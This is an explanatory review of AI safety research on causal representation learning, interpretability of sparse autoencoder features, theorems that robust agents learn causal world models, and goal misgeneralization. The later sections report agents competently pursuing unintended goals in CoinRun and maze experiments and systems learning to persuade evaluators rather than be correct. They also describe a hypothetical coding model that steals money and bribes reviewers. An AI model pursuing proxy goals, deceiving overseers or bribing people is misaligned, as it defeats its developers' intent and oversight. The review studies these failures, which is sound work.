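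The test checks only assumptions about how hidden variables turn into images, because the experimenters chose the causal model themselves. Success would have been weaker evidence than failure, since most real systems are messier than a tunnel with five inputs. Gamella and colleagues wrote in their conference abstract that all three methods fail to recover the causes. After discussions with Locatello and others, they corrected some technical statements, and they now write in the abstract that the methods fail to consistently recover the causes, which better fits the multiview result.

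No published method appears to have passed this test since. Much of the later work has used simulations, where the true causes are known. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports exactly recovering a four-variable graph from 10,000 simulated images of balls and a seesaw, each reduced to 256 black or white pixels. *CausalVerse* (2025) provides more realistic simulated scenes, and *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) uses them to test combinations of CRL with ordinary training objectives. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead treats a learned variable as a measurement of a hidden cause and scores whether it measures only that cause. The paper applies this score to real ecological video as well as simulations, but the score helps detect failures rather than prevent them.

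### Testing an explanation of a neural network

Safety researchers are interested in a different hidden system, the inside of an AI model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a neural network computes its answers. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and intervene on every part of a network with perfect precision, which nobody can do with the weather or an economy. But they do not know which combinations of parts correspond to meaningful variables.

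Geiger and colleagues start with a simple algorithm that a person proposes as an explanation of a network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if interventions on its variables have the same effects as matching interventions on the network. For example, a network that adds three numbers might add the first two and then add the third. To test this hypothesis, we run the network on 4, 5 and 6 and record the activations (the numbers inside the network) that supposedly hold the first sum, 9. We then run it on 1, 2 and 3 and paste in the recorded activations. If the hypothesis is right, the network should answer 12, which is 9 + 3. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention, and the hypothesis's score is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer.

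A variable is usually spread over many neurons, so researchers first have to learn a map from the activations to the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under mild conditions, any network matches any algorithm if the map can be any reversible function. When different inputs always produce different activations, the activations keep all the information in the input, so a powerful enough map can carry out the algorithm itself. In one experiment, language models with random, untrained weights could not work out who receives something in a sentence that names two people, yet the maps reached a perfect score.

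Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only linear maps, which assumes that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts are stored nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) replies that nobody has yet found a causal variable stored that way in a pretrained large language model, although there are examples in small networks. The assumption therefore looks reasonable for now, but current searches would miss a variable that only a nonlinear map could reveal. A high score with a linear map is good evidence that the network behaves like the algorithm on the inputs tested, but it does not show that this is the only algorithm that fits.

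This approach needs a person to supply the variables. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) instead tests a method for learning them, though on artificial systems with three or six hidden factors. In two of its settings, the recovered factors had average correlations of 0.76 to 0.93 with the true ones.

Chen and colleagues applied CRL to real language models, though on a small scale. They had AI models write stories in three styles (news, fairy tale and plain text) and fed the stories to six language models. From each model's final activations, they tried to recover three variables (the story's background, condition and ending) and the causal arrows between them. By common sense, the background should influence the other two and the condition should influence the ending. Their algorithm found 15 of the 18 expected arrows across the six models, including all three in half of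 the models.

This suggests that the activations preserve some information about how the parts of a story relate to one another. Chen and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so the study does not show that the models use these variables to produce text. They also fixed the number of variables in advance and matched the variables to keywords that an AI model supplied. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

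In 2024, Rajendran and colleagues proposed the less demanding goal of recovering chosen concepts without the full causal structure. According to Chen and colleagues, this may require far fewer environments. A single concept might be enough for an overseer with one question, such as whether a model is treating a request as a test. But finding that concept would not show what causes it or what else in the model depends on it.

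### Are sparse autoencoder features identifiable?

The most widely used tool for finding concepts in language models, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), makes no use of environments or causal graphs. It learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, … and writes each activation as a sum of a few of them:

activation ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_K d_K, with at most k of the weights z different from zero

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) used 4,096 directions to describe activations of 768 numbers each, with 40 directions active at a time. Researchers name a direction, often called a feature, by looking at the texts that activate it.

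A dictionary with more directions than dimensions can allow several equally good descriptions of the same activation. Suppose it contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and two may be active at once. The activation (2, 1) equals both 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) and 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1). Both descriptions are exact and use two features, but they imply different concepts are present. Nelson and colleagues prove that such ambiguity can remain even when every training run learns the same dictionary.

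They also prove that the ambiguity shrinks towards zero as the reconstruction becomes exact, if the directions that occur together are distinct enough and appear in varied enough combinations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes heavy overlap between directions as probably unavoidable in large language models.

Researchers check identifiability by training several SAEs that differ only in their random starting point. Paulo and Belrose (2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*) trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of features were shared between runs. They recommend treating the features as a useful way to break down activations, rather than as a complete list of what the model uses.

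Nelson and colleagues modified the standard SAE to make it more stable. On artificial data with a known dictionary, the active features in two runs of their most elaborate version overlapped by 99.7%, compared with 11% for the standard SAE. As with the light tunnel, success on artificial data did not reliably predict performance on a real system. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the same version reached 37.5%, slightly below the standard SAE's 39.8%. A simpler change, which lets a feature have a negative weight, raised the overlap to 63%.

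The unstable features may matter less than these figures suggest. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on activations from GPT-2, an older language model. A feature from one SAE reappeared in about 75% of the others on average, and most features reappeared either in nearly all of them or in almost none. Paulo and Belrose used a different model and a dictionary eight times as large, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Removing unstable features did little harm to the model's predictions, but removing far fewer stable ones did much more. The unstable features also tended to respond to surface details such as fragments of words.

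The individual directions differed between runs but lay in roughly the same region of activation space, so they were not pure noise. For instance, if a model stores something in a plane, each SAE may learn a different pair of axes for that plane, much like the learner that rotated height and brightness.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct a model's activations well without learning reproducible features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with others trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). SAEs trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as those trained on 500 million. But in one configuration for the model Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features closely matched those of the SAE trained on 500 million tokens, rising to 29% with 50 million tokens.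 A plausible explanation of a feature also doesn't guarantee that it reflects something the model learned. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs trained on random, untrained language models still produced features with plausible explanations.

### Asking a model about the right variable

Suppose a model that writes software has one internal variable for whether its code is safe and another for whether a reviewer will think so. If overseers could find both variables, they could read the first directly. That would be substantial progress on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a system to report what it believes about things its trainers cannot check.

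Nelson and colleagues call identifiability a "bare minimum" for such uses. They argue that if two SAEs find different concepts behind the same behaviour, they cannot both have found the true mechanism. This is persuasive for claims about individual features, but an overseer might still use a region that every run finds, even if the runs divide it differently.

Identifiability fixes the variables only up to relabelling, so the overseers would have an unnamed list and would still need to find the entry that means "safe". That would be real progress, because 12 yes-or-no labels could in principle pick the right entry out of 4,096 candidates, if each label ruled out half of those left. But a label can separate two variables only where they differ and someone knows the truth. If reviewers are right about every piece of code that anyone can check, "safe" and "judged safe by reviewers" both fit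 all the labels. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe the same limit for models of human preferences, where nobody can separate the effects of perfectly correlated features.

Engineers can create some of the missing cases by planting bugs that reviewers overlook. The variable for "safe" should then respond to the bug, while the variable for the reviewer's opinion should not. This works for flaws that people know how to plant, but for flaws that nobody understands, overseers would have to trust that the variable they chose still represents safety.

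A more basic objection is that the list may contain no entry for "safe". The theorems of CRL assume that a definite set of variables produced the data and give conditions for recovering them, but they do not establish that people have words for those variables. A model might track dozens of narrow properties of code, none of which matches what reviewers mean by safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that even a feature with one clear meaning may not be a causally meaningful unit. And if a model represents some things in regions without preferred axes, there may be no fact about which individual variables in those regions are the real ones.

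Causal abstraction partly answers this objection, because it starts from a human concept and tests whether something in the network plays the same role. If the test fails, overseers know not to rely on reading that concept from the part of the network they examined. A variable can also be useful without a familiar name. Doctors rely on laboratory readings that mean nothing to patients, because they know what those readings predict. Overseers could use an unfamiliar internal variable in the same way if its link to the outcome they care about still holds after a distribution shift. Bengio's Scientist AI proposal is meant to avoid the naming problem by expressing hidden causes as statements in ordinary language from the start.

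## Whether an agent that adapts to change must have a causal world model

Looking for causal variables inside an AI system makes sense only if the system has learned some. Richens and Everitt studied what can be inferred about this from an agent's choices. They proved that an agent that keeps choosing well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, whatever its architecture or training. How useful this result is to safety researchers depends on how wide the range has to be and on what "learned" means.

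Similar claims go back to 1970, when Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem. Richens and Everitt note that the theorem shows only that some optimal regulator acts as a fixed function of the system's state, and that this function could be trivial, although many readers take the theorem to mean that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Researchers also knew that an accurate causal model is enough for choosing well after a known change, but not whether an agent could manage without one, since neural networks can exploit many non-causal regularities.

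### Adding an agent to the causal graph

The theorems use causal influence diagrams (CIDs), which are causal graphs with added nodes for an agent's decisions and its utility, the quantity the agent tries to maximize. Arrows run into a decision from the variables the agent can observe when it decides, and into the utility from the variables that determine it. Every variable has a fixed mechanism except the decisions, which the agent's policy determines.

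Ceriscioli and Mohan, in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, give the example of an AI system that controls a garden sprinkler. The system observes the month, which affects the chance of rain. Rain and the sprinkler both make the grass wet. The utility goes up if the grass is wet and down if the sprinkler runs. If June becomes drier, the best policy for June changes, even though the system observes the same thing as before.

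Richens and Everitt represent such changes as local interventions, each of which alters one variable by a rule that ignores all the others, such as setting it to a fixed value, adding 3 to it, or swapping yes and no. They also allow mixtures, in which each of several interventions happens with a given probability. Their main theorem concerns an agent that has an optimal policy for every mixture of local interventions on the environment's variables. For almost all CIDs that meet their assumptions, these policies together determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility, directly or through what the agent observes.

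### Reading a probability from a bet

For example, suppose an agent bets on whether a hidden variable Y is 0 or 1, and scores 1 for a correct bet and 0 for a wrong one. Y is 1 with probability 0.4, so the agent bets on 0. An observer who sees this bet can infer only that the probability of Y being 1 is below 0.5.

Now the observer tells the agent that, with probability q, someone will set Y to 1. The chance that Y is 1 becomes q + 0.4(1 − q). The best bet switches from 0 to 1 when this chance reaches 0.5, which happens at q = 1/6. An observer who tries different values of q and finds the switch at 1/6 can work backwards:

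P(Y = 1) = (0.5 − q) / (1 − q) = (1/3) / (5/6) = 0.4

The same method reveals the direction of an arrow. Suppose a second hidden variable, X, is 1 half the time. Y is 1 in 70% of cases where X is 1 and in 10% of cases where X is 0. These figures fit both X → Y and Y → X, but the two graphs lead to different bets once the observer sets X.

| Graph | After setting X to 0 | After setting X to 1 |
|---|---|---|
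| X → Y | Y is 1 with probability 0.1, and the bet switches at q = 4/9 | Y is 1 with probability 0.7, and the agent bets on 1 from the start |
| Y → X | Y is 1 with probability 0.4, and the bet switches at q = 1/6 | Y is 1 with probability 0.4, and the bet switches at q = 1/6 |

To measure the 0.7, the observer mixes in do(Y = 0) instead, and the bet switches to 0 at q = 2/7. Switch points are more informative than the bets, because an influence too weak to change the bet still moves the switch point.

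The full proof starts at the utility and works backwards. Once the observer knows how the utility's direct causes behave, similar tests reveal the causes of those causes, and so on. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* uses the same reasoning to explain the theorem intuitively, arguing that an agent that controls its utility despite disturbances has to take account of everything that directly or indirectly affects that utility.

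Real agents make mistakes, so a second theorem covers agents whose regret never exceeds some limit δ. In the betting case, the two bets are almost equally good near q = 1/6. An agent with a regret of up to 0.02 may therefore switch anywhere between 0.15 and 0.183, and the observer's estimate of P(Y = 1) will lie between 0.388 and 0.412. If the limit is 0.04, the estimate will lie between 0.375 and 0.423, a range about twice as wide. Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The recovered graph may also lack arrows whose effects are too weak to distinguish from this error. They tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables and recovered causal models from the choices of imperfect agents.

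A third theorem proves the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret policies after any such intervention and for any utility that depends on the same variables.

### What the proof assumes

The observer must know the agent's utility function, because every step of the calculation uses it. The decision must not affect anything in the environment that matters to the utility, which is true of diagnosing a patient but not of treating one. There must also be no single decision that is best in all circumstances, because an agent could then always take it and learn nothing. The words "almost all" exclude finely balanced cases, such as one where X changes how widely Y varies but the utility depends only on Y's average.

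The most demanding assumption is the range of shifts, because the agent must choose well after every mixture of local interventions on every variable, including variables it never observes. Nobody has shown that any real AI system does this outside toy problems. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer shifts to reveal part of the causal model, but their theorems do not determine which part. Coping with one particular shift may require very little causal knowledge. In the transportability example with ten causes, a predictor that used only an effect of Y did best in the new environment.

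The agent in the theorems also receives a description of each shift. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes their result more general, since an agent that adapts without the description could be given it and ignore it. But without the description, an agent must get information about the shift another way. If the bettor observes nothing and is not told q, it cannot switch at 1/6, so it does not meet the theorem's condition.

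Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, study an agent that already has a causal model but must work out which shift has happened. The agent keeps a probability for every combination of hidden state and possible shift, and updates these probabilities as it observes more. They prove that the planning problem keeps the mathematical form that standard planning algorithms rely on. The observations may still not reveal which shift happened. For example, if a fair coin starts to land heads 75% of the time, someone may be turning half the tails into heads, or turning all the tails into heads and half the heads into tails.

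The theorems also imply a limit on what training can achieve. In the hospital example, the same X-ray data fitted two opposite causal graphs. A system trained only on those data is not guaranteed to diagnose well after both a change in the disease rate and a change in the images, because doing so depends on the direction of the causal arrow. Richens and Everitt conclude that adapting to such shifts implicitly involves causal discovery. Unlabelled images from the new hospital could help in principle, because a known change in the disease rate will change how often shadows appear only if the disease causes the shadow.

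They present this as a justification for causal representation learning. It supports the field's aim, because strong guarantees of robustness require causal knowledge, but developers may not need the field's methods, since ordinary training on varied enough data might teach a system that knowledge.

### Agents that change their environment

Most agents that worry safety researchers affect their surroundings. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the first theorem to such agents and also covers tasks with several decisions in sequence and partly hidden states. Under some conditions, an observer can recover the full causal model from a single robust agent and work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

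An earlier workshop version assumes that the observer already knows which variables the decision directly affects, and with what probabilities, and it considers only perfectly optimal agents. The running time of its method also grows exponentially with the number of variables. Twenty yes-or-no variables have over a million combinations of values, and the observer needs many queries for each combination tested.

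*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers changes in the agent's goal instead of changes in its environment. The environment has fixed rules and a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and reach. The agent receives goals such as reaching one state and then another, or completing either of two such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in the sequence. The agent's chance of success on every goal up to depth n is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is the bound on its failure rate.

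A world model here is an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. To find it, a tester offers the agent either-or goals and watches which half it pursues. For example, suppose that pressing a button opens a door 30% of the time. The agent could aim for the door to open on fewer than k of its next 100 presses, or on k or more. A good agent will change its choice when k is near 30. Richens and colleagues prove that a tester can recover every such probability to within this error:

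|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent on goals of depth 101, the error for an event with a probability of 0.5 is at most 0.1. At depth 10,001, it is at most 0.01. So even an agent that often fails must encode an accurate model if it maintains this success rate on deep enough goals. The error shrinks faster with depth if the agent is nearly perfect.

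But the agent need not encode much about rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.1%, the agent that reaches depth 101 may encode any probability from 0 to about 0.7%. Some events that overseers most want to foresee, such as accidents, may be this rare.

Agents that pursue only immediate results are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's policy can be optimal for every goal it must reach with its next action and still contain no information about the transition probabilities. They also trained agents on random experience in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which made the error bound meaningless. The models recovered from the agents were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

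Reaching many goals requires less causal knowledge than adapting to many shifts. Suppose each state has two variables, X and Y, and X influences Y within the same time step. To plan, the agent only needs to know how likely each combination of X and Y is after each action. Those probabilities generally fit both X → Y and Y → X. The agent could therefore achieve every goal in its own environment and still choose badly after someone intervened on X.

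### Building the causal structure in

If robust agents need causal models, developers might do better to build them in. Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, tested this on seven simulated systems with 10 or 20 variables. A planner used a learned model to predict what each action would cause over three steps, and rejected any it predicted to be unsafe. One of the models tested learned a separate mechanism for each variable and treated an action as an intervention, while the others were ordinary neural networks.

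The score measures unsafe choices. It is 0 for a planner that uses the true mechanisms and 1 for a planner that assumes nothing will change. On the 10-variable systems, the causal model recovered the true graph in all 15 training runs. It scored 0.25, against 0.31 for the best alternative, a difference that could be due to chance. When actions changed two variables at once, which never happened in training, the causal model scored 0.18, against 0.28. One would expect causal structure to help here, because separate mechanisms can combine in ways that were absent from the training data.

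The advantage disappeared when the causal model had to learn its own hidden variables instead of using the observed ones. Its score rose to 0.68, worse than every alternative, because setting a learned variable did not have the same effect as setting the real one. The systems were small and artificial, and the paper withdraws its first version's claim of a much larger safety benefit. But the result fits the difficulty causal representation learning has had in recovering usable variables from raw data.

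### When behaviour in one place says little about another

The theorems so far require observing an agent under a very large set of shifts or goals. Developers usually have records from only a few environments and want to know what the agent will do in the next one. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much developers can predict from such records. They assume that the agent maximizes its expected utility according to some causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training environment.

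Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. The outcome also depends on a blood pressure marker that is either 0 or 1. In training, 40% of patients recover on A and 60% on B. The hospital then wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug that fixes the marker at 1. The researchers construct two causal models that fit all the training data equally well.

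| Situation | Recover on A | Recover on B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, according to either model | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the second drug, according to the first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the second drug, according to the second model | 80% | 40% | A |

Nobody can tell from the system's past choices which model it has learned, so nobody can tell which treatment it will choose.

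The reason is that the training data don't show how the 60% of patients with the marker at 0 would respond if it were 1. Among the other 40%, who had the marker at 1, half recovered on A and all recovered on B. With the second drug, recovery could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 80% on A and from 40% to 100% on B. Under the agent's model, B could be up to 40 points worse than A or up to 80 points better.

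Bellot and colleagues turn this into an exact test. An observer can rule out a decision only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some alternative. This is easier when the new situation was already common in training. For example, 90% of patients might have had the marker at 1, with 80% of patients on B both having the marker at 1 and recovering, compared with 30% on A. Then B would help at least 80% of patients and A at most 40%, so the agent would not choose A.

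Records from several environments make the ranges narrower. But if the agent knows only that some mechanism has changed, and not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision, however much data they have. Predictions also become weaker if the agent may have learned a proxy goal. For example, if at least 90% of patients who recover by the intended measure also recover by the agent's own measure, B could be as much as 64 points worse than A by the agent's measure, instead of 40. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, they cannot rule out anything from the records.

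These limits do not contradict the earlier theorems. In the betting case, a single bet on 0 was consistent with every probability below 0.5, and the observer found that the probability was 0.4 only by trying many interventions. To extract a full causal model from behaviour, overseers would likewise have to observe the agent's choices under the shifts they worry about. They could describe those shifts to the agent or simulate them, but the results would help only if the agent chose the same way in a real shift.

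### What overseers could do with the model

Richens and Everitt hope that overseers can extract causal models from capable agents and inspect them. Researchers have used causal models to formally define harm, deception, manipulation and intent, but safety methods based on these definitions need a causal model of the situation, which is hard to build by hand. An agent that performs well in a domain nobody understands could supply one. Richens and colleagues add that the extracted model should become more accurate as the agent gets better at long-horizon tasks, which is also when safety concerns become more pressing. Slides by the Causal Incentives research group (2024) still list extracting these models from agents as future work.

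The extracted model would describe the environment but not the agent's goal. The proofs take the goal as given, and a wrong assumption about it can distort the model. Suppose the bettor gets 1.5 points for a correct bet on 0 and 1 point for a correct bet on 1. It will switch to betting on 1 when the chance that Y is 1 reaches 0.6, at q = 1/3. An observer who assumes equal rewards will calculate P(Y = 1) as 0.25 instead of 0.4.

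In this small example, the observer could discover the mistake by setting Y at random with a known probability and finding that the agent switches at 0.6 instead of 0.5. This works because the observer already knows that only Y and the bet matter to the agent. Overseers of a real system may not know which variables its goal depends on, as in cases of goal misgeneralization.

A causal model is as useful for harmful goals as for harmless ones. By the third theorem, an agent with an accurate model has all the information it needs to pursue any utility that depends on the same variables. Richens and Everitt suggest that this may explain how training on narrow objectives can produce general competence. According to the Causal Incentives slides, robust agents can understand harm and manipulation. Such an agent could use that understanding to avoid manipulating people or to get better at it. The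 theorems are therefore as much about capability as about safety, and they give developers a reason to train agents in more varied environments.

They also imply that if an environment is too complex or unpredictable for an agent to learn how it works, the agent cannot be reliably good at long tasks there. It would have to keep learning as it acts, and the speed of its interaction with the world would limit how fast it could learn.

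### A model in the policy or in the machinery

Richens and Everitt prove that the agent's policy contains the same information as a causal model, because an observer could calculate one from the other. The claim that an agent "must have learned a causal model" is about this information, though it is easy to misread as a claim about the agent's internal parts. For example, a bettor could follow a written rule to bet on 0 when q is below 1/6 and on 1 otherwise. An observer can recover the number 0.4 even though it appears nowhere in the rule. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem does not show that an agent uses its world model to plan.

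An agent that handles many variables is unlikely to be a list of such rules. A yes-or-no variable allows four local interventions: leave it alone, flip it, set it to yes or set it to no. Twenty such variables allow about a trillion combinations, even before mixing them with different probabilities. A network of practical size would have to compute its responses from something more compact, and a causal model is an obvious candidate. An internal model is therefore plausible, but the theorems do not prove that there is one, let alone that it has separate parts for separate variables.

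Evidence about a network's internal parts has to come from examining them. Richens and Everitt cite an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had developed an internal representation of the board. When they edited this representation, the network's predicted moves changed to match, even for board positions outside the training data. The experiment shows more about how one network works than the theorems do, but it concerns the current state of a simple game rather than a causal model of an open environment.

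A tester can extract a model from an agent's policy without access to the network's weights and without guessing where in the network the model might be. But if the agent has learned accurate facts about its environment and plans badly with them, its choices may not reveal those facts, while examining its internal activations might.

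## What goal misgeneralization is and when training leaves it possible

In goal misgeneralization, a system stays competent after a distribution shift but uses its model of the world to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Researchers have produced it in small games and in a language model, and a 2026 theorem gives conditions under which developers cannot rule it out. The theorem does not cover which goals training tends to favour, and the likelihood of goal misgeneralization depends on this.

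### The CoinRun experiments

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues reported the first experiments designed to show this failure. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn reward. Their best-known example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. They trained the agent on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right beside a wall, and then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

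The training levels varied a great deal, but the coin's position relative to the end of the level did not, so "get the coin" and "go right" were not separated. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent missed far fewer coins in the test, and moving it in more levels helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that moving the coin a short distance was enough. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere.

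The coin slightly affected the original agent's behavior. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent missed somewhat fewer coins than one that could not see them would have. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's score, so the agent was probably hitting most of its coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar small advantage of 3.63% and suggests that the agent had simply become better at staying alive.

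Langosco and colleagues found the same failure in mazes. An agent trained with cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then trained agents with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner, so that heading for the corner no longer always worked. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

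In a third game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it got distracted by the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the game trying to collect those.

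### How it differs from other failures

A system that breaks down in a new situation has lost its competence, which is usually less dangerous than competently pursuing the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues show the contrast with an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that always chose the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle. It collected one penalty after another, although it could observe its own rewards, and so did worse than an agent that did nothing, which would have scored about zero.

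Goal misgeneralization differs from the problem of a wrongly specified reward, which gives bad behaviour a high score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at answering correctly. In CoinRun, the reward was correct, and an agent that ran past the coin earned nothing. So one way to distinguish the two failures is to check how the training reward would score the bad behaviour.

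This check is not always conclusive. InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting when asked. If its training contained few harmful requests, it may have learned to be informative whatever the request, which would be goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers in training to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such advice. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings had been inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues do not decide whether this was goal misgeneralization.

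Image classifiers that rely on spurious features are another borderline case. Shah and colleagues suggest that the pneumonia networks, which scored well partly by recognizing the hospital, can be described as having the unintended goal of detecting it. Langosco and colleagues think goals and capabilities are hard to separate in a system that only labels images. In a game, the capability is roughly knowing how the world works and the goal is roughly knowing what earns reward, but a classifier has no such division.

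To deceive its developers, a system with a wrong goal would also have to know that they would object to that goal and behave well to keep them from finding out. The CoinRun agent had a wrong goal but hid nothing. Shah and colleagues imagine a coding model that has learned to aim for getting its code accepted instead of making it useful. At first, writing useful code is the best way to get it accepted. Later, when the model understands its situation better, it steals money and bribes people to accept whatever it writes. They call the story implausible as written but know of no technical reason that rules it out. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, likewise treats goal misgeneralization as a possible motive for deception, which becomes dangerous once a system is intelligent and aware of its situation.

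### When a system counts as having a goal

All these distinctions assume that we can tell when a system has a goal. Langosco and colleagues propose comparing two explanations of an agent's path, one in which it is pursuing a reward and one in which it is a device giving a fixed response to whatever is in front of it. The agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward in the new situation and its path is more probable under the goal-directed explanation.

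They tested the method on artificial paths through a grid. For paths that went efficiently to where the goal used to be, it gave a probability of over 99.9% that an agent with a goal had produced them. For paths that mostly wandered at random, the probability was 7%. The calculation needs a list of possible goals and a probability for each, and it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

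Shah and colleagues use a looser definition that applies to any learning system. A system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the system performs the corresponding task well without further adjustment. The system doesn't need to represent the goal internally or want to reach it. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if a little extra training or a better prompt would get the system to achieve the intended goal in the new situation. Otherwise, it is a capability failure.

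One of their examples involves no reinforcement learning. They gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues in which it had to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, so the model always had to ask for their values first. When they then asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. By their definition, Gopher had the goal of asking at least one question before answering, though many people would call this a habit.

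Whether we call a learned behavior a goal or a habit matters if the two words lead to different predictions. A system with a goal should find another route when someone blocks the usual one, while a system with only a habit may fail. By this standard, there is good reason to say the CoinRun agent had a goal, because it reached the end of levels it had never encountered.

But it is hard to say exactly what the agent's goal was. It had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, two different proxies that required the same moves in training.

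Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents have consistent preferences in situations they were not trained on. They trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross in a maze, and some of the agents had to find a second object after the first. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, for 276 pairs. If an agent's preferences are consistent, a single score for each object should predict its choices. Scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. These agents therefore had something like stable preferences among objects, although a simple attraction to certain shapes and colours would produce the same result.

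### How training leaves more than one goal open

Shah and colleagues give an example of the problem that involves no neural network. An assistant learns to book flights by searching for a scoring rule that reproduces Alice's past choices. Alice dislikes high prices, night flights and, above all, stops. Her rule is −1 × price − 5 × stops, minus 3 for a night flight. The assistant happens to find the rule +1 × price − 5 × stops, plus 2 for a night flight.

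| Situation | Flight | Score by Alice's rule | Score by the assistant's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past choice | Price 7, non-stop, night | −10 | 9 |
| Past choice | Price 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Past choice | Price 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| New choice | Price 4, non-stop, day | −4 | 4 |
| New choice | Price 9, non-stop, night | −12 | 11 |

Both rules pick the non-stop night flight in the past choice, so that choice is no evidence against the assistant's rule. But if two non-stop flights are available, the assistant books the expensive night flight, which Alice likes less. It has not lost any ability, since changing three numbers would make it book the right flight.

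An agent's own success can also create the new situation. In another game, Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for eating apples and penalized it when monsters caught it. It could also collect shields, which destroyed monsters but earned no reward. They trained it in games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and then let it play for 200 steps. After destroying the monsters, it kept collecting shields when it could have collected more apples. Agents trained in games of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, did not have this problem.

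Another experiment had no separate test. An agent received reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. While the agent was still unskilled, chopping faster always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and then received almost no reward for a long time before it learned to chop less. In a version where trees could not regrow once all were gone, the agent never recovered.

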